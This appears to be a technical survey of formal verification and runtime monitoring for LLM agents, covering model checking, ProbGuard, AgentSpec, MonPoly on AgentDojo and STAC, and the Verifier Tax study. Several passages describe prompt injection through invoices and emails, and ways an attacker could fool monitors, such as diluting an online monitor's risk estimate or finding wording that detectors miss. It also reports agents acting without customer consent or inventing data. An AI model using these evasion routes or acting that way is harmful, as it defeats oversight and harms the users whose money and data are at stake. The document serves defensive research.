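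Opus wrote mostly in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing the states and steps of a system. The standard TLA+ checker, TLC, limits the size of the system instead of the number of steps. In an example from Mészáros and colleagues, three computers that must elect a leader have 38 reachable states, and nine computers have more than a million. If TLC finds no errors with three computers, that does not prove the system is correct with nine. General proofs are harder to automate. The same team's pipeline of language models produced just over 3,000 machine-checked proofs from more than 16,000 pairs of TLA+ specifications and properties.

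Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, call the SDK result good news but argue that it does not show the code to be correct. Opus read the code and wrote its own description of it, and a proof about that description does not cover anything the description omits. On one benchmark, specifications written by leading models were almost always grammatical but matched the real code only about 46% of the time. When asked to describe etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps a group of servers in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code.

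A faulty model matters much less for finding bugs than for ruling them out. If it produces a counterexample, a programmer can try it on the real code and discard it if the bug doesn't occur, which takes some time. But if it produces no counterexample, the programmer has nothing to try on the code. For example, if the model of the payment harness assumed that the manager always answers one request before the agent sends another, the checker would report no race between approvals, though the real harness could still have one.

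The tool must also be able to express the rule. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, notes that TLA+ properties must be true or false of each run separately. The payment company might want to check that text hidden in an invoice never changes which transfers the harness permits. This requires comparing two runs that differ only in the invoice text, so no single run can show a breach. Engineers can sometimes check such a rule by putting two copies of the system in one model and comparing them. TLA+ also can't express claims about frequency, such as "95% of requests finish within five milliseconds".

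Others have since tried to make models match the code more closely. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes how a testing company had Claude Fable 5.2 write TLA+ models of two production Raft libraries. The team ran the real libraries under test and checked that the models allowed each recorded run. It corrected bugs in the code and gaps in the models until every test run matched and the main safety properties had proofs. People reviewed the properties by hand. This is much stronger evidence than a model nobody has compared with the code, but the proofs apply to the models rather than the code, and the evidence that the two match comes from tests.

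Verifying the code itself avoids the problem. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. But as Antithesis notes, that work models only sequential code. It therefore cannot cover the race conditions in the Agent SDK, and faults of that kind still require a hand-checked or tested model.

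### AgentVerify: accuracy on fifteen scenarios

AgentVerify, a framework published in April 2026, applies temporal logic to agents. It supplies 23 rule templates, such as "a high-risk tool needs prior approval", and represents the language model as a nondeterministic choice inside a finite-state machine. However, its best-performing component checks traces after the agent has finished. This can show whether a recorded run broke a rule, but it does not search other runs the agent could have produced.

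AgentVerify's main result is an accuracy of 86.67%, or 13 of 15 scenarios, with a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 96%. Three repetitions gave identical results, so they hardly reduce the uncertainty. Simple conditions checked before and after each action caught 12 of the 15, so temporal logic caught only one more scenario than a much simpler method. AgentVerify's own runtime monitor caught one violation in 15.

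The reported accuracy of 95.33% on the eight easier scenarios is also hard to reconcile with the design. If accuracy means the share of scenarios judged correctly, as the overall figures imply, eight scenarios run three times can give 22 correct out of 24 (91.67%) or 23 out of 24 (95.83%), but no value in between.

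## Probabilistic model checking of an agent's choices

A bounded model checker can show that an agent could pay an unapproved supplier, but not how likely this is. In probabilistic model checking, the engineer assigns a probability to each step, and the checker calculates the chance that a run ever reaches an unsafe state.

### The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state

The simplest model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. Suppose the payment agent is waiting for a manager to approve a large invoice. At each step there is a 90% chance that it keeps waiting, a 9% chance that the approval arrives and the harness pays, and a 1% chance that a bug makes the harness pay on an approval meant for another invoice. The chain has three states, "waiting", "paid"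 and "breach", and a run ends when it reaches either of the last two.

Let P(s, s′) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and x(s) the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. Then:

- x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state
- x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′) for every other state, summing over all next states s′

For the waiting agent, the third line gives

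x(waiting) = 0.90 · x(waiting) + 0.09 · 0 + 0.01 · 1

so x(waiting) = 0.01 / 0.10, or 10%. A risk of 1% per step becomes 10% per run because the agent spends ten steps waiting on average.

With many intermediate states, the checker solves all the equations together. If the matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving between intermediate states, and the vector r holds each one's chance of a breach at the next step, then

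x = (I − Q)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of (I − Q)⁻¹ are the expected numbers of visits to each state, which is ten in the example. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses the same formula, from the classical theory of Markov chains, to calculate how often agents succeed.

A company may care only about the first k steps. The waiting agent's chance of a breach within k steps is 0.1 · (1 − 0.9ᵏ), or about 6.5% for ten steps. Level V2 of the scale Tuan and Sanyal propose for the Trust Certificate concerns bounded probabilities of this kind.

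Engineers write such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probability limits to temporal operators. "The chance of ever reaching a breach is at most 5%" becomes

P≤0.05 [ eventually breach ]

and the waiting agent fails this requirement.

A Markov chain has no place for decisions. A Markov decision process adds them by giving each state a set of actions, each with its own probabilities. Suppose the waiting agent can also trust a statement on the invoice that the manager has already agreed. It then pays at once, and one such statement in five is false. The highest possible chance of a breach satisfies

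x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

which for the waiting state is the larger of 0.90 · x(waiting) + 0.01 and 0.20. The solution is 20%, which the agent reaches by trusting the invoice. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives 10%, for an agent that always waits.

The maximum holds for every possible way of choosing, including choices that depend on the whole history, so it covers any language model, but it is often too pessimistic to be useful. If the harness lets the agent send money without any check, the maximum chance of an unapproved payment is 100%, however rarely a particular model would make one. A more informative figure depends on knowing what that model chooses.

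### Exact checking in a small closed world

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool that prompts a language model for an action in every state the model can reach. The user supplies a Markov decision process that describes the environment, a template that turns each state into a prompt, and a parser that turns each reply into an action. The tool starts at the initial state, gets an action from the model, and adds every state that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. These actions, one for each state, form the model's policy and reduce the decision process to a Markov chain. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of reaching an unsafe state.

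The team tested five small open models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the first, the agent must reach a frisbee in the far corner of a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. The agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In the other two, a taxi must avoid running out of fuel, and a trader must increase its capital without going bankrupt. For comparison, the team also checked agents trained on each task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

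| Agent | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect safety on the lake is weak evidence of skill, because it can never reach the frisbee. Its chain has only four states, and even the shortest route passes through seven squares. An agent that always answered "up" would slide back and forth along the top row and produce the same four states and ten transitions. The taxi results are also limited, because the prompt gave the model the taxi's position and fuel but not the passenger's location. A zero in that column therefore doesn't show whether the taxi could do its job.

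The problems were small, with the language models reaching 6 to 11 states in the taxi task, 4 to 17 on the lake and 48 to 691 in the stock market. Eleven of the fifteen checks finished within 34 seconds. Querying the language model took nearly all of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the lake.

Llama's largest check covered 691 states in 678 seconds, about one state per second. At that speed, a model that tracks whether a manager has approved each of twenty invoices would take twelve days to check, and one with thirty invoices would take 34 years.

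### Known probabilities, no memory and repeatable answers

The calculation is exact only if the environment's probabilities are right, as they are on the frozen lake, where the task's designers chose them. Nobody has a similar table for how often a supplier sends a forged approval or how long a manager takes to reply. If the company estimates those numbers, the checker's answer is only as accurate as the estimates.

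The method also requires a memoryless agent, whose choice depends only on the current state. Gross and colleagues ensured this by building a fresh prompt for every state. An ordinary harness appends each tool result to the prompt, so the model may choose differently in the same state depending on earlier results. An engineer could include the whole history in the state, but if each tool call has ten possible results, ten calls have ten billion possible histories.

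Finally, the language model must always give the same answer in the same state. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so Gross and colleagues fixed the starting point of the random number generator. Suppose that at each step while waiting, the payment agent keeps waiting nine times out of ten and trusts the invoice the other time. A single query would probably record "wait", and the checker would then calculate the chance of a breach as exactly 10%, when the real agent's chance is about 15%. A checker might be able to include both choices if it had the probability of each answer, but the software that ran the models for this study did not provide it.

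The result also applies only to one combination of model, prompt template and parser. Rewording the prompt may change the policy, and the company would then have to query every state again.

### ProbGuard: a Markov chain learned from logs

When an engineer can't specify the environment or query the model in every state, they can estimate the Markov chain from records of the agent's past actions. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, describe a monitor that does this, which they later renamed ProbGuard. It predicts rule violations and intervenes before they happen.

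The engineer first collects traces and reduces each moment to a list of yes/no facts. In one of the paper's examples, the facts are whether a fork is inside a microwave and whether the microwave is on, which gives four symbolic states, one of them unsafe. With k facts there are up to 2ᵏ states, and the engineer can rule out combinations and transitions that make no sense.

ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from each state to every other state. Suppose the payment agent reached the state "large invoice, no approval" once in each of 200 logged runs. In 196 of them it asked for approval, and in 4 it paid anyway. The raw estimate of the risk is 4/200, or 2%.

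Raw counts have a weakness, because an event that never appears in the logs gets a probability of zero. Laplace smoothing corrects this by adding a small number α to the count of every permitted transition. If the agent left state i a total of nᵢ times, nᵢⱼ of them to state j, and mᵢ next states are permitted, the estimate is

P(i, j) = ( nᵢⱼ + α ) / ( nᵢ + α · mᵢ )

With α = 1 and two permitted next states, the estimated chance of an unapproved payment is (4 + 1)/(200 + 2) = 5/202, or about 2.5%. If the logs had contained no such payments, the estimate would be 1/202, or about 0.5%, instead of zero.

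The rules about which transitions make sense need care, because the published algorithm counts only transitions that the engineer has marked as possible. If the engineer wrongly marks one as impossible, the algorithm ignores it even when it appears in the logs.

ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. In the microwave example, this chance is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside. With a limit of 5%, the monitor intervenes as soon as the fork goes in, two steps before the danger. It can stop the agent, ask the user, or send the language model a warning and ask it to reconsider. ProbGuard can calculate the risk for every state in advance, so checking it during a run takes only milliseconds for probabilistic models with up to 32 states.

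### How many runs an estimate needs

ProbGuard comes with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. It has two parameters: ε, the largest acceptable error, and δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding it. If x is the true probability of the event and x̂ the estimate, the guarantee is

Pr( |x̂ − x| > ε ) ≤ δ

For a single probability estimated from n independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows that the left side is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of runs needed:

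n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence therefore takes about 18,400 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many.

The 200 runs in the payment example guarantee an error of no more than 9.6 percentage points, which is of little use for a risk estimated at 2.5%. The bound is loose for rare events because the formula has to hold for any probability. A calculation specific to 4 breaches in 200 runs puts the true rate between about 0.5% and 5%, so a company with a 3% limit still could not tell whether the agent met it.

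In an estimate of a transition probability, n is the number of visits to the state, not the number of agent runs. If one run in fifty reaches the state "large invoice, no approval", 18,400 visits require about 920,000 runs.

Errors can also grow when the checker combines transitions. In the three-state example, suppose the logs give a breach rate of 1.5% per step instead of the true 1%, with the chance of waiting still at 90%. This half-point error raises the estimated risk for the whole run by five points, from 10% to 15%. Wang and Sun measure this effect with a conditioning number, an upper bound on the ratio of the final error to the largest transition error. It ranged from 1 to 481 for their household agents. For errors of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence, the strongest form of the guarantee required between 530 and 100,000 traces.

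For self-driving cars, the conditioning number was between 10 million and 100 million because the car stayed in the same symbolic state more than 99.9% of the time. Wang and Sun therefore dropped smoothing and used a weaker guarantee that needs only 185 to 1,016 traces. But without smoothing, events missing from the logs again count as impossible.

The experiments used 30 traces per scenario. With that many traces, the formula above guarantees an error of at most 25 percentage points, which is larger than the 10% predicted risk at which the strictest setting intervened. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their samples fall below the bounds but argue that the monitor works well in practice. The PAC guarantee therefore does not cover the monitor they tested, and the evidence for it is experimental.

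### The household and driving experiments

The household agent used GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, to carry out chores in a simulated home. ProbGuard learned a chain for each task.

| Intervention | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if risk exceeds 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop if risk exceeds 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if risk exceeds 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
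| Stop if risk exceeds 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Ask the model to reconsider if risk exceeds 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The last row is the source of a figure that Dantas and colleagues feature prominently in their review, a 65.37% cut in unsafe actions by a household agent. The figure is the relative reduction in unsafe runs, not single actions. The share of unsafe runs fell from 40.63% to 14.07%, so about one run in seven still became unsafe. With the monitor, the agent completed 47.74% of tasks, which is 80.4% of its completion rate without the monitor. The review reports 80.4% as the task completion rate itself.

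A run can both complete its task and become unsafe, so the table does not show how many tasks the agent completed safely. The share of tasks completed safely was somewhere between 34% and 48% with the warning and between 19% and 59% without any monitor, so the monitor could have raised or lowered it.

Stopping the agent at a predicted risk of 10% nearly eliminated unsafe runs, mostly by preventing the agent from finishing any tasks. In the first version of the paper, a monitor with hand-written rules cut unsafe runs to 19.79% with no loss of completed tasks. ProbGuard's warning prevented more unsafe runs than those rules but lowered task completion by almost 12 percentage points. The comparison also favours ProbGuard because it had data from 30 earlier runs of each task, which would not be available for a new kind of task.

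Wang and Sun also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car. It raised no false alarms on safe drives when it intervened only above a predicted risk of 70%. The false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 50%, and 100% at a threshold of 30%. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, came at one of these two lower thresholds. A monitor that raises an alarm on every drive will predict every collision, so long warnings at such thresholds are weak evidence that ProbGuard can predict collisions.

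In a difficult left turn, for example, the learned chain predicted a 41.58% chance of collision when the car was moving with nobody in the way, and 56.78% when another road user had priority. The predicted risk was above 30% even in the safest ordinary situation.

It is unclear how much warning the monitor gave without false alarms. In the first version of the paper, with the limit at 70%, the monitor missed six of seven violations and predicted the seventh 0.35 seconds ahead. Dantas and colleagues report warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms, but rate the certainty of that claim as very low.

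### AgentGuard: updating the model as the agent runs

ProbGuard learns its Markov chain before the agent runs, whereas *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model during the run. AgentGuard adds each tool call to its transition counts and periodically uses Storm to recalculate the probabilities. It can alert a person or trigger a response when a probability crosses a limit.

AgentGuard also learns a Markov decision process instead of a Markov chain, which separates the agent's choices from their results. For example, an agent that repairs software chooses to run the tests, which may then pass, fail or time out. Koohestani applied AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. In the paper's illustration, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. The monitor could estimate the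 chance of a successful repair and the number of cycles left, so a company could stop an agent stuck in a loop.

AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no measurements of safety or accuracy. Its proposed measure of success is optimistic because it takes the maximum over all the agent's possible choices. In the waiting example, the highest chance of a properly approved payment is 90%. An agent that always trusts the invoice would achieve only 80%, but the monitor would still show 90%. To predict what the agent will do, the calculation should use the choices recorded in the agent's logs. The maximum is more suitable for unsafe outcomes, where it gives the worst case.

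Updating during use helps when behaviour changes gradually, but old data can mask a sudden change. Suppose the logs contain 10,000 runs with 10 breaches, and the company then installs a new version of the language model that breaches the rule in 5% of runs. After 100 more runs with 5 breaches, the combined estimate is only 0.15%. The company could discard the old counts whenever the model changes, but the monitor would then have almost no evidence when the agent's behaviour was least familiar. ProbGuard has the same problem, since its chain describes the version that produced the logs.

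### When the states leave out what matters

Both systems rely on people to choose the states, and a poor choice can make an accurate estimate useless. Suppose 8 of the 200 large invoices contained a forged approval, and the agent paid half of those and none of the others, so the true risk was 50% for invoices with a forged approval and zero for the rest. If the states do not record whether an invoice claims an approval, all 200 runs pass through the same state, and the monitor estimates a risk of 2.5% for every invoice. With a 5% limit, it would never intervene. More data would make the average more precise without revealing the two groups. Wang and Sun state that their guarantee does not cover errors of this kind.

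*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) tries to find better states automatically by building them from an agent's logs. The idea resembles an older method in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008), where a checker starts with a coarse model and looks for a breach of the rule. If the breach it finds is impossible in the detailed model, the checker refines the coarse model and tries again, until it has either a proof or a genuine breach. It can do this because it has a detailed model to compare against, whereas logs contain only the runs that happened.

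An agent's history can affect its next choice even when the states describe its present situation well. After a manager has refused its request twice, a payment agent may be more likely to look for another way to pay, but a chain with a single "no approval" state gives it the same risk as an agent that has not asked yet. The engineer can add the number of refusals to the state. Wang and Sun did something similar for traffic laws, recording among other facts whether the car had broken the law in the past 100 frames. But each extra fact leaves fewer observations of each state.

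*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests for this problem by checking whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. On 15 sets of artificial traces in which the last two states did matter, the test rejected the simple chain every time. Comparing the lengths of successful runs never rejected it, so a chain can match run lengths and still misrepresent the agent's behaviour. The test has not yet been tried on raw traces from real agent benchmarks, and it could miss a model that reacts to something it read fifty steps earlier. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, instead use a learning algorithm that infers hidden states and can separate moments that look alike but tend to lead to different futures.

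A warning or refusal may also change what the agent does next, and the earlier runs used to build ProbGuard's chain may not include such cases. Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that refusals are rare in models' training data, so a blocked agent may make more mistakes, each of which may lead to others. If so, the predicted risk would be least reliable just after the monitor intervened.

### When somebody chooses the worst case

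A learned probability reflects the conditions under which the company collected its logs. If no invoice in 200 runs contained a particular attack, smoothing gives the resulting breach a probability of about 0.5%, no matter how often an attacker later uses that attack. An attacker could also lower an online monitor's risk estimate by first sending thousands of harmless invoices.

A decision process can represent an attacker as someone who makes choices rather than as a source of random events. In the waiting example, the maximum risk was 20% because one statement of approval in five was false. If an attacker writes the invoice, the statement is always false, and the maximum becomes 100%. The second figure is more useful to a company that expects attacks, and calculating it requires no estimate of how common they are. The way to lower it is to have the harness stop the agent from paying just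 because an invoice says the payment is approved.

Some checks are unavoidably probabilistic, such as a detector that looks for personal information in outgoing messages. Suppose a company runs two detectors that each miss 5% of messages containing personal information. Both would miss 0.25% of these messages if their mistakes were independent, but 5% if they missed the same ones. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the chance of a policy violation that holds however the mistakes are related. For these two detectors, the limit is 5%. However, the miss rates are estimated from past messages, and an attacker who finds wording that both detectors miss can push the violation rate above the limit.

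## Runtime monitors on recorded attacks and in live tasks

ProbGuard and AgentGuard estimate how likely a breach is, whereas an ordinary runtime monitor checks the agent's actions against a rule. That check is only as reliable as the record of those actions, and the records in current benchmarks for agent attacks are poor.

### Checking a rule one event at a time

A monitor can check the payment rule without rereading the whole trace at every step, because "once A" is true at step i if A is true at that step or if "once A" was already true at the step before:

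onceᵢ(A) = Aᵢ ∨ onceᵢ₋₁(A)

The monitor therefore needs to store only a list of approved pairs. If approvals expire after 24 hours, it also stores the time of each pair's latest approval and deletes expired entries.

| Event | Approved pairs in memory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| read_invoice(7) | none | undecided |
| approved(A, 14,000) | (A, 14,000) | undecided |
| transfer(A, 14,000) | (A, 14,000) | undecided |
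| transfer(B, 14,000) | (A, 14,000) | violated |

The verdict is "violated" if every possible continuation of the run breaks the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation obeys it, and "undecided" if some break it and others obey it. The payment rule cannot become "satisfied" while the agent is still running, because the next call might breach it. A rule such as "eventually verify the customer's identity" is undecided until the agent does so, and then it is satisfied. Without a deadline, the bank's reporting rule stays undecided for ever. Some monitors split "undecided" into two verdicts, depending on whether the run would comply if it ended now.

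To prevent a breach, the monitor must reach its verdict before the tool runs. It adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace and blocks the call if the verdict is "violated". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such monitor, Agent-C. It translates the trace and all the rules into one formula and uses an SMT solver to check whether any compliant continuation exists.

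Checking the rules together can catch an action that would make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens but may never close the audit log. Each rule on its own permits the agent to open the audit log, but once the log is open, the agent cannot obey both. Agent-C would refuse the call that opens the log.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor which can only watch a program's steps and halt it can enforce only safety properties.

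Suppose a monitor halts every run that breaks a certain rule and leaves compliant runs alone. It must halt a bad run after a finite number of steps, having seen only those steps. It would also halt any other run that began with the same steps, so none of those runs can be compliant. Every violation of the rule therefore occurs within a finite number of steps, which is the definition of a safety property.

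The payment rule meets this condition, but "every approved supplier eventually gets paid" does not. A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. For example, if a rule requires a receipt after every transfer, a monitor that can make its own tool calls can send the receipt itself. Agent-C cannot make its own tool calls, so it cannot make a model close a file. If the agent tries to finish while a file is still open, Agent-C records that the run ended in error.

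Even some safety properties are out of reach in practice, such as the bank's 15-day deadline, which halting the agent cannot enforce.

### Rules about single calls

Many monitors for agents use simpler rules than these. Each rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when a user tells an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob, the transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, make a predefined call, or have the language model reconsider.

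A rule like this is easy to read and quick to evaluate. Checks took about one to three milliseconds, while the agents' runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average.

The payment limit would fit this format if it depended only on the amount, since the amount is part of the call. The approval is harder to check because it happened earlier. AgentSpec allows a check to read the whole run, but an engineer has to write that check as a Python function. A reviewer who sees the condition "not_approved" in a rule must read the function to find out whether it compares amounts, whether approvals expire and who can grant them. In temporal logic, those conditions are part of the rule itself.

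Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs (79%). The figure rises to 91%, in line with the "over 90%" in the paper's abstract, without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the requested flaw. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run.

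AgentSpec cut a household robot's completion of hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories, while its completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. People had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so these results show how well such rules handle foreseen hazards.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Many attacks on agents consist of calls that look ordinary one at a time. For example, a transfer may be dangerous only because the payee's account number came from an attacker's email. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules that take earlier events into account catch such attacks. They replayed runs that other researchers had recorded and published, rather than running agents themselves. They checked these runs with MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal-logic rules that can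 include time limits and variables for data such as payees.

The recordings came mainly from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents do office tasks involving banking, travel, Slack messaging and a general workspace, and some of the material they read contains planted instructions. STAC has 483 recorded attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful last step.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each of the form

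always ( risky(a) → once approved(a) )

The rules cover actions that destroy something, switch off a protection, move money, send data out, or change a device or setting. A program categorized each tool by words in its name, such as "delete" or "transfer", and identified approvals the same way, from words such as "confirm".

On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful step in 347 chains, or 71.8%. Three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same number, so a software error is unlikely to explain the result. STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

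The main AgentDojo figures come from recordings of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| AgentDojo setting | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Across recorded runs of 22 models, the monitor's general rules detected 48.4% to 91.7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs. A company could not let a monitor with so many false alarms block actions automatically. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules only to select runs for a person to review.

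In about half of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier, which would leave time to intervene. But the rules flag types of action, so an early alarm may have been triggered by a legitimate step that happened to come before the harmful one.

### Why the alarms were imprecise

The rules flag a risky action unless somebody approved it, but the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The condition "once approved" is therefore false in every run, so each rule flags every action of the kind it covers. A simple list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts. Banking had the most false alarms because its legitimate tasks and the attacks both involve moving money.

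The approvals are missing because in AgentDojo the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can reply to what the agent proposes. STAC allows several user messages, but the user gives permission before the harmful step in only three of its 483 chains.

Better tool labels would not have solved this. When Kekatos and colleagues replaced the automatic labels of 54 tools with hand-assigned ones, detection on AgentDojo rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but alarms on benign runs also rose, from 29.3% to 43.9%. The corrected labels marked more kinds of action as risky, and those actions also occur in benign runs.

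Looking for approvals in tool names also caused mistakes. At first the program searched for "ack" to find acknowledgements, but this also matched "slack", so each call to a tool for adding or removing Slack users counted as an approval and silenced later alarms in the same run. Kekatos and colleagues disclose that they corrected this after seeing the results. In one STAC chain, the agent calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes data. The monitor raised no alarm because it counted the agent's own call as an approval.

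The recordings give the order of events but no clock times. A monitor therefore cannot check them for conditions that might separate honest work from attacks, such as "the customer consented within the past 24 hours" or "no more than two changes to a device in six hours". Kekatos and colleagues tried such rules on logs they wrote themselves. The monitor MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after a consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. This shows that MonPoly can handle time limits, but not how many real attacks such limits would catch.

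### The known-payee rule

The banking recordings do contain one useful piece of history. Before paying, an agent often looks up past transactions, and the results list the accounts involved. Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the general rule about money with a narrower one:

always ( transfer(p) → once known_payee(p) )

Here known_payee(p) means that account p has appeared earlier as the sender or recipient in a transaction record. Suppose an agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The monitor raises no alarm if the recipient's account appears in those transactions, but it does if the account number appears only in the text of an email, even though the agent calls the same three tools in the same order in both cases.

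This cut alarms on benign banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The 44% is lower than the 79.2% in the table because it covers the money rule alone. A similar rule for email, which allows only recipients from the user's contacts and calendar, cut alarms on benign runs from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

In the banking runs, the narrower rule flagged six of 25 benign runs, while the general rule flagged eleven. With so few runs, the narrower rule's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 43%. A larger set of 700 benign runs from many models supports the direction of the change, since the narrower rule removed 75 alarms. It could not have added any, because it flags only transfers that the general rule also flags.

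Even a 24% false-alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking. If one run in a thousand contained an attack, this rule would raise about 340 false alarms for each attack caught, compared with about 47 for Tether. Some of the rule's false alarms would be legitimate first payments to new suppliers, which it can't distinguish from attacks. Checking for a recorded approval of the payee could separate the two.

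An attacker can also forge data in a trace, but in these tests the weakness was removed by a stricter rule on which sources the monitor accepts for payee and contact details.

### What a trace should record

To find out whether approvals are generally hard to record, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Its policy requires the agent to get the customer's agreement before changing anything. Customers sent about seven messages per run, compared with one in AgentDojo. The customer gave permission before the agent changed a record in 52.5% of the τ-bench runs and 0.6% of those in STAC.

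The missing approvals are therefore a fault of the attack benchmarks, which their designers could fix. τ-bench cannot replace these benchmarks, because its recordings have no labelled attacks from which to measure a detection rate. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would have both approvals and labelled attacks, but its designers would still have to record approvals as separate events. In τ-bench, permission appears only in the customer's sentences, so a monitor would have to interpret ordinary language to find it.

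Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields:

| Fields | What a rule could use them for |
|---|---|
| timestamp, session_id | applying time limits and separating this run from earlier ones |
| actor, tool, action, object, recipient | identifying who did what, to which item and for whom |
| source, trust_domain | checking where a value came from and whether to rely on it |
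| approval_id | linking an action to the approval that covers it |
| state_before, state_after | checking what the action changed |

The attack benchmarks now supply the tool and action, and some of the objects and recipients. The harness has the remaining information when it makes a tool call, so recording it would take little extra work. The payment company would also need to record the amount, which has no separate field in the list. It would need a working approval step too, since the approval_id field stays empty if nobody can approve anything.

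Better records would still leave some harms undetected. On R-Judge, a third set of recordings, the five rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe runs, and also flagged 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe runs involved harmful text, such as bad advice or private information, and contained no suspicious sequence of actions.

### The verifier tax

A recorded agent cannot react to a monitor, but a live agent that is blocked may find a proper way to finish, give up, or try something worse. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens on τ-bench. It found that a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings. The review by Dantas and colleagues reports this finding.

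They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Each model ran in three setups: alone, with a planner and a general checker, and with a planner and a checker that also had the safety policy. Each model attempted every task three times in each setup, for a total of 2,970 runs. The checker was the same language model as the agent with different instructions, not a formal monitor. When it rejected a call, the agent received the reason and could try again.

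The main measure was the safe success rate:

SSR = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ · (1 − Vᵢ)

Rᵢ is 1 if run i leaves the database in the correct final state, and Vᵢ is 1 if the run contains at least one violation. Both are 0 otherwise. A violation could be changing an account before verifying the customer's identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit agreement, or inventing data such as a customer number.

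| Model and domain | Success, no checker | Success, policy checker | Safe success, no checker | Safe success, policy checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

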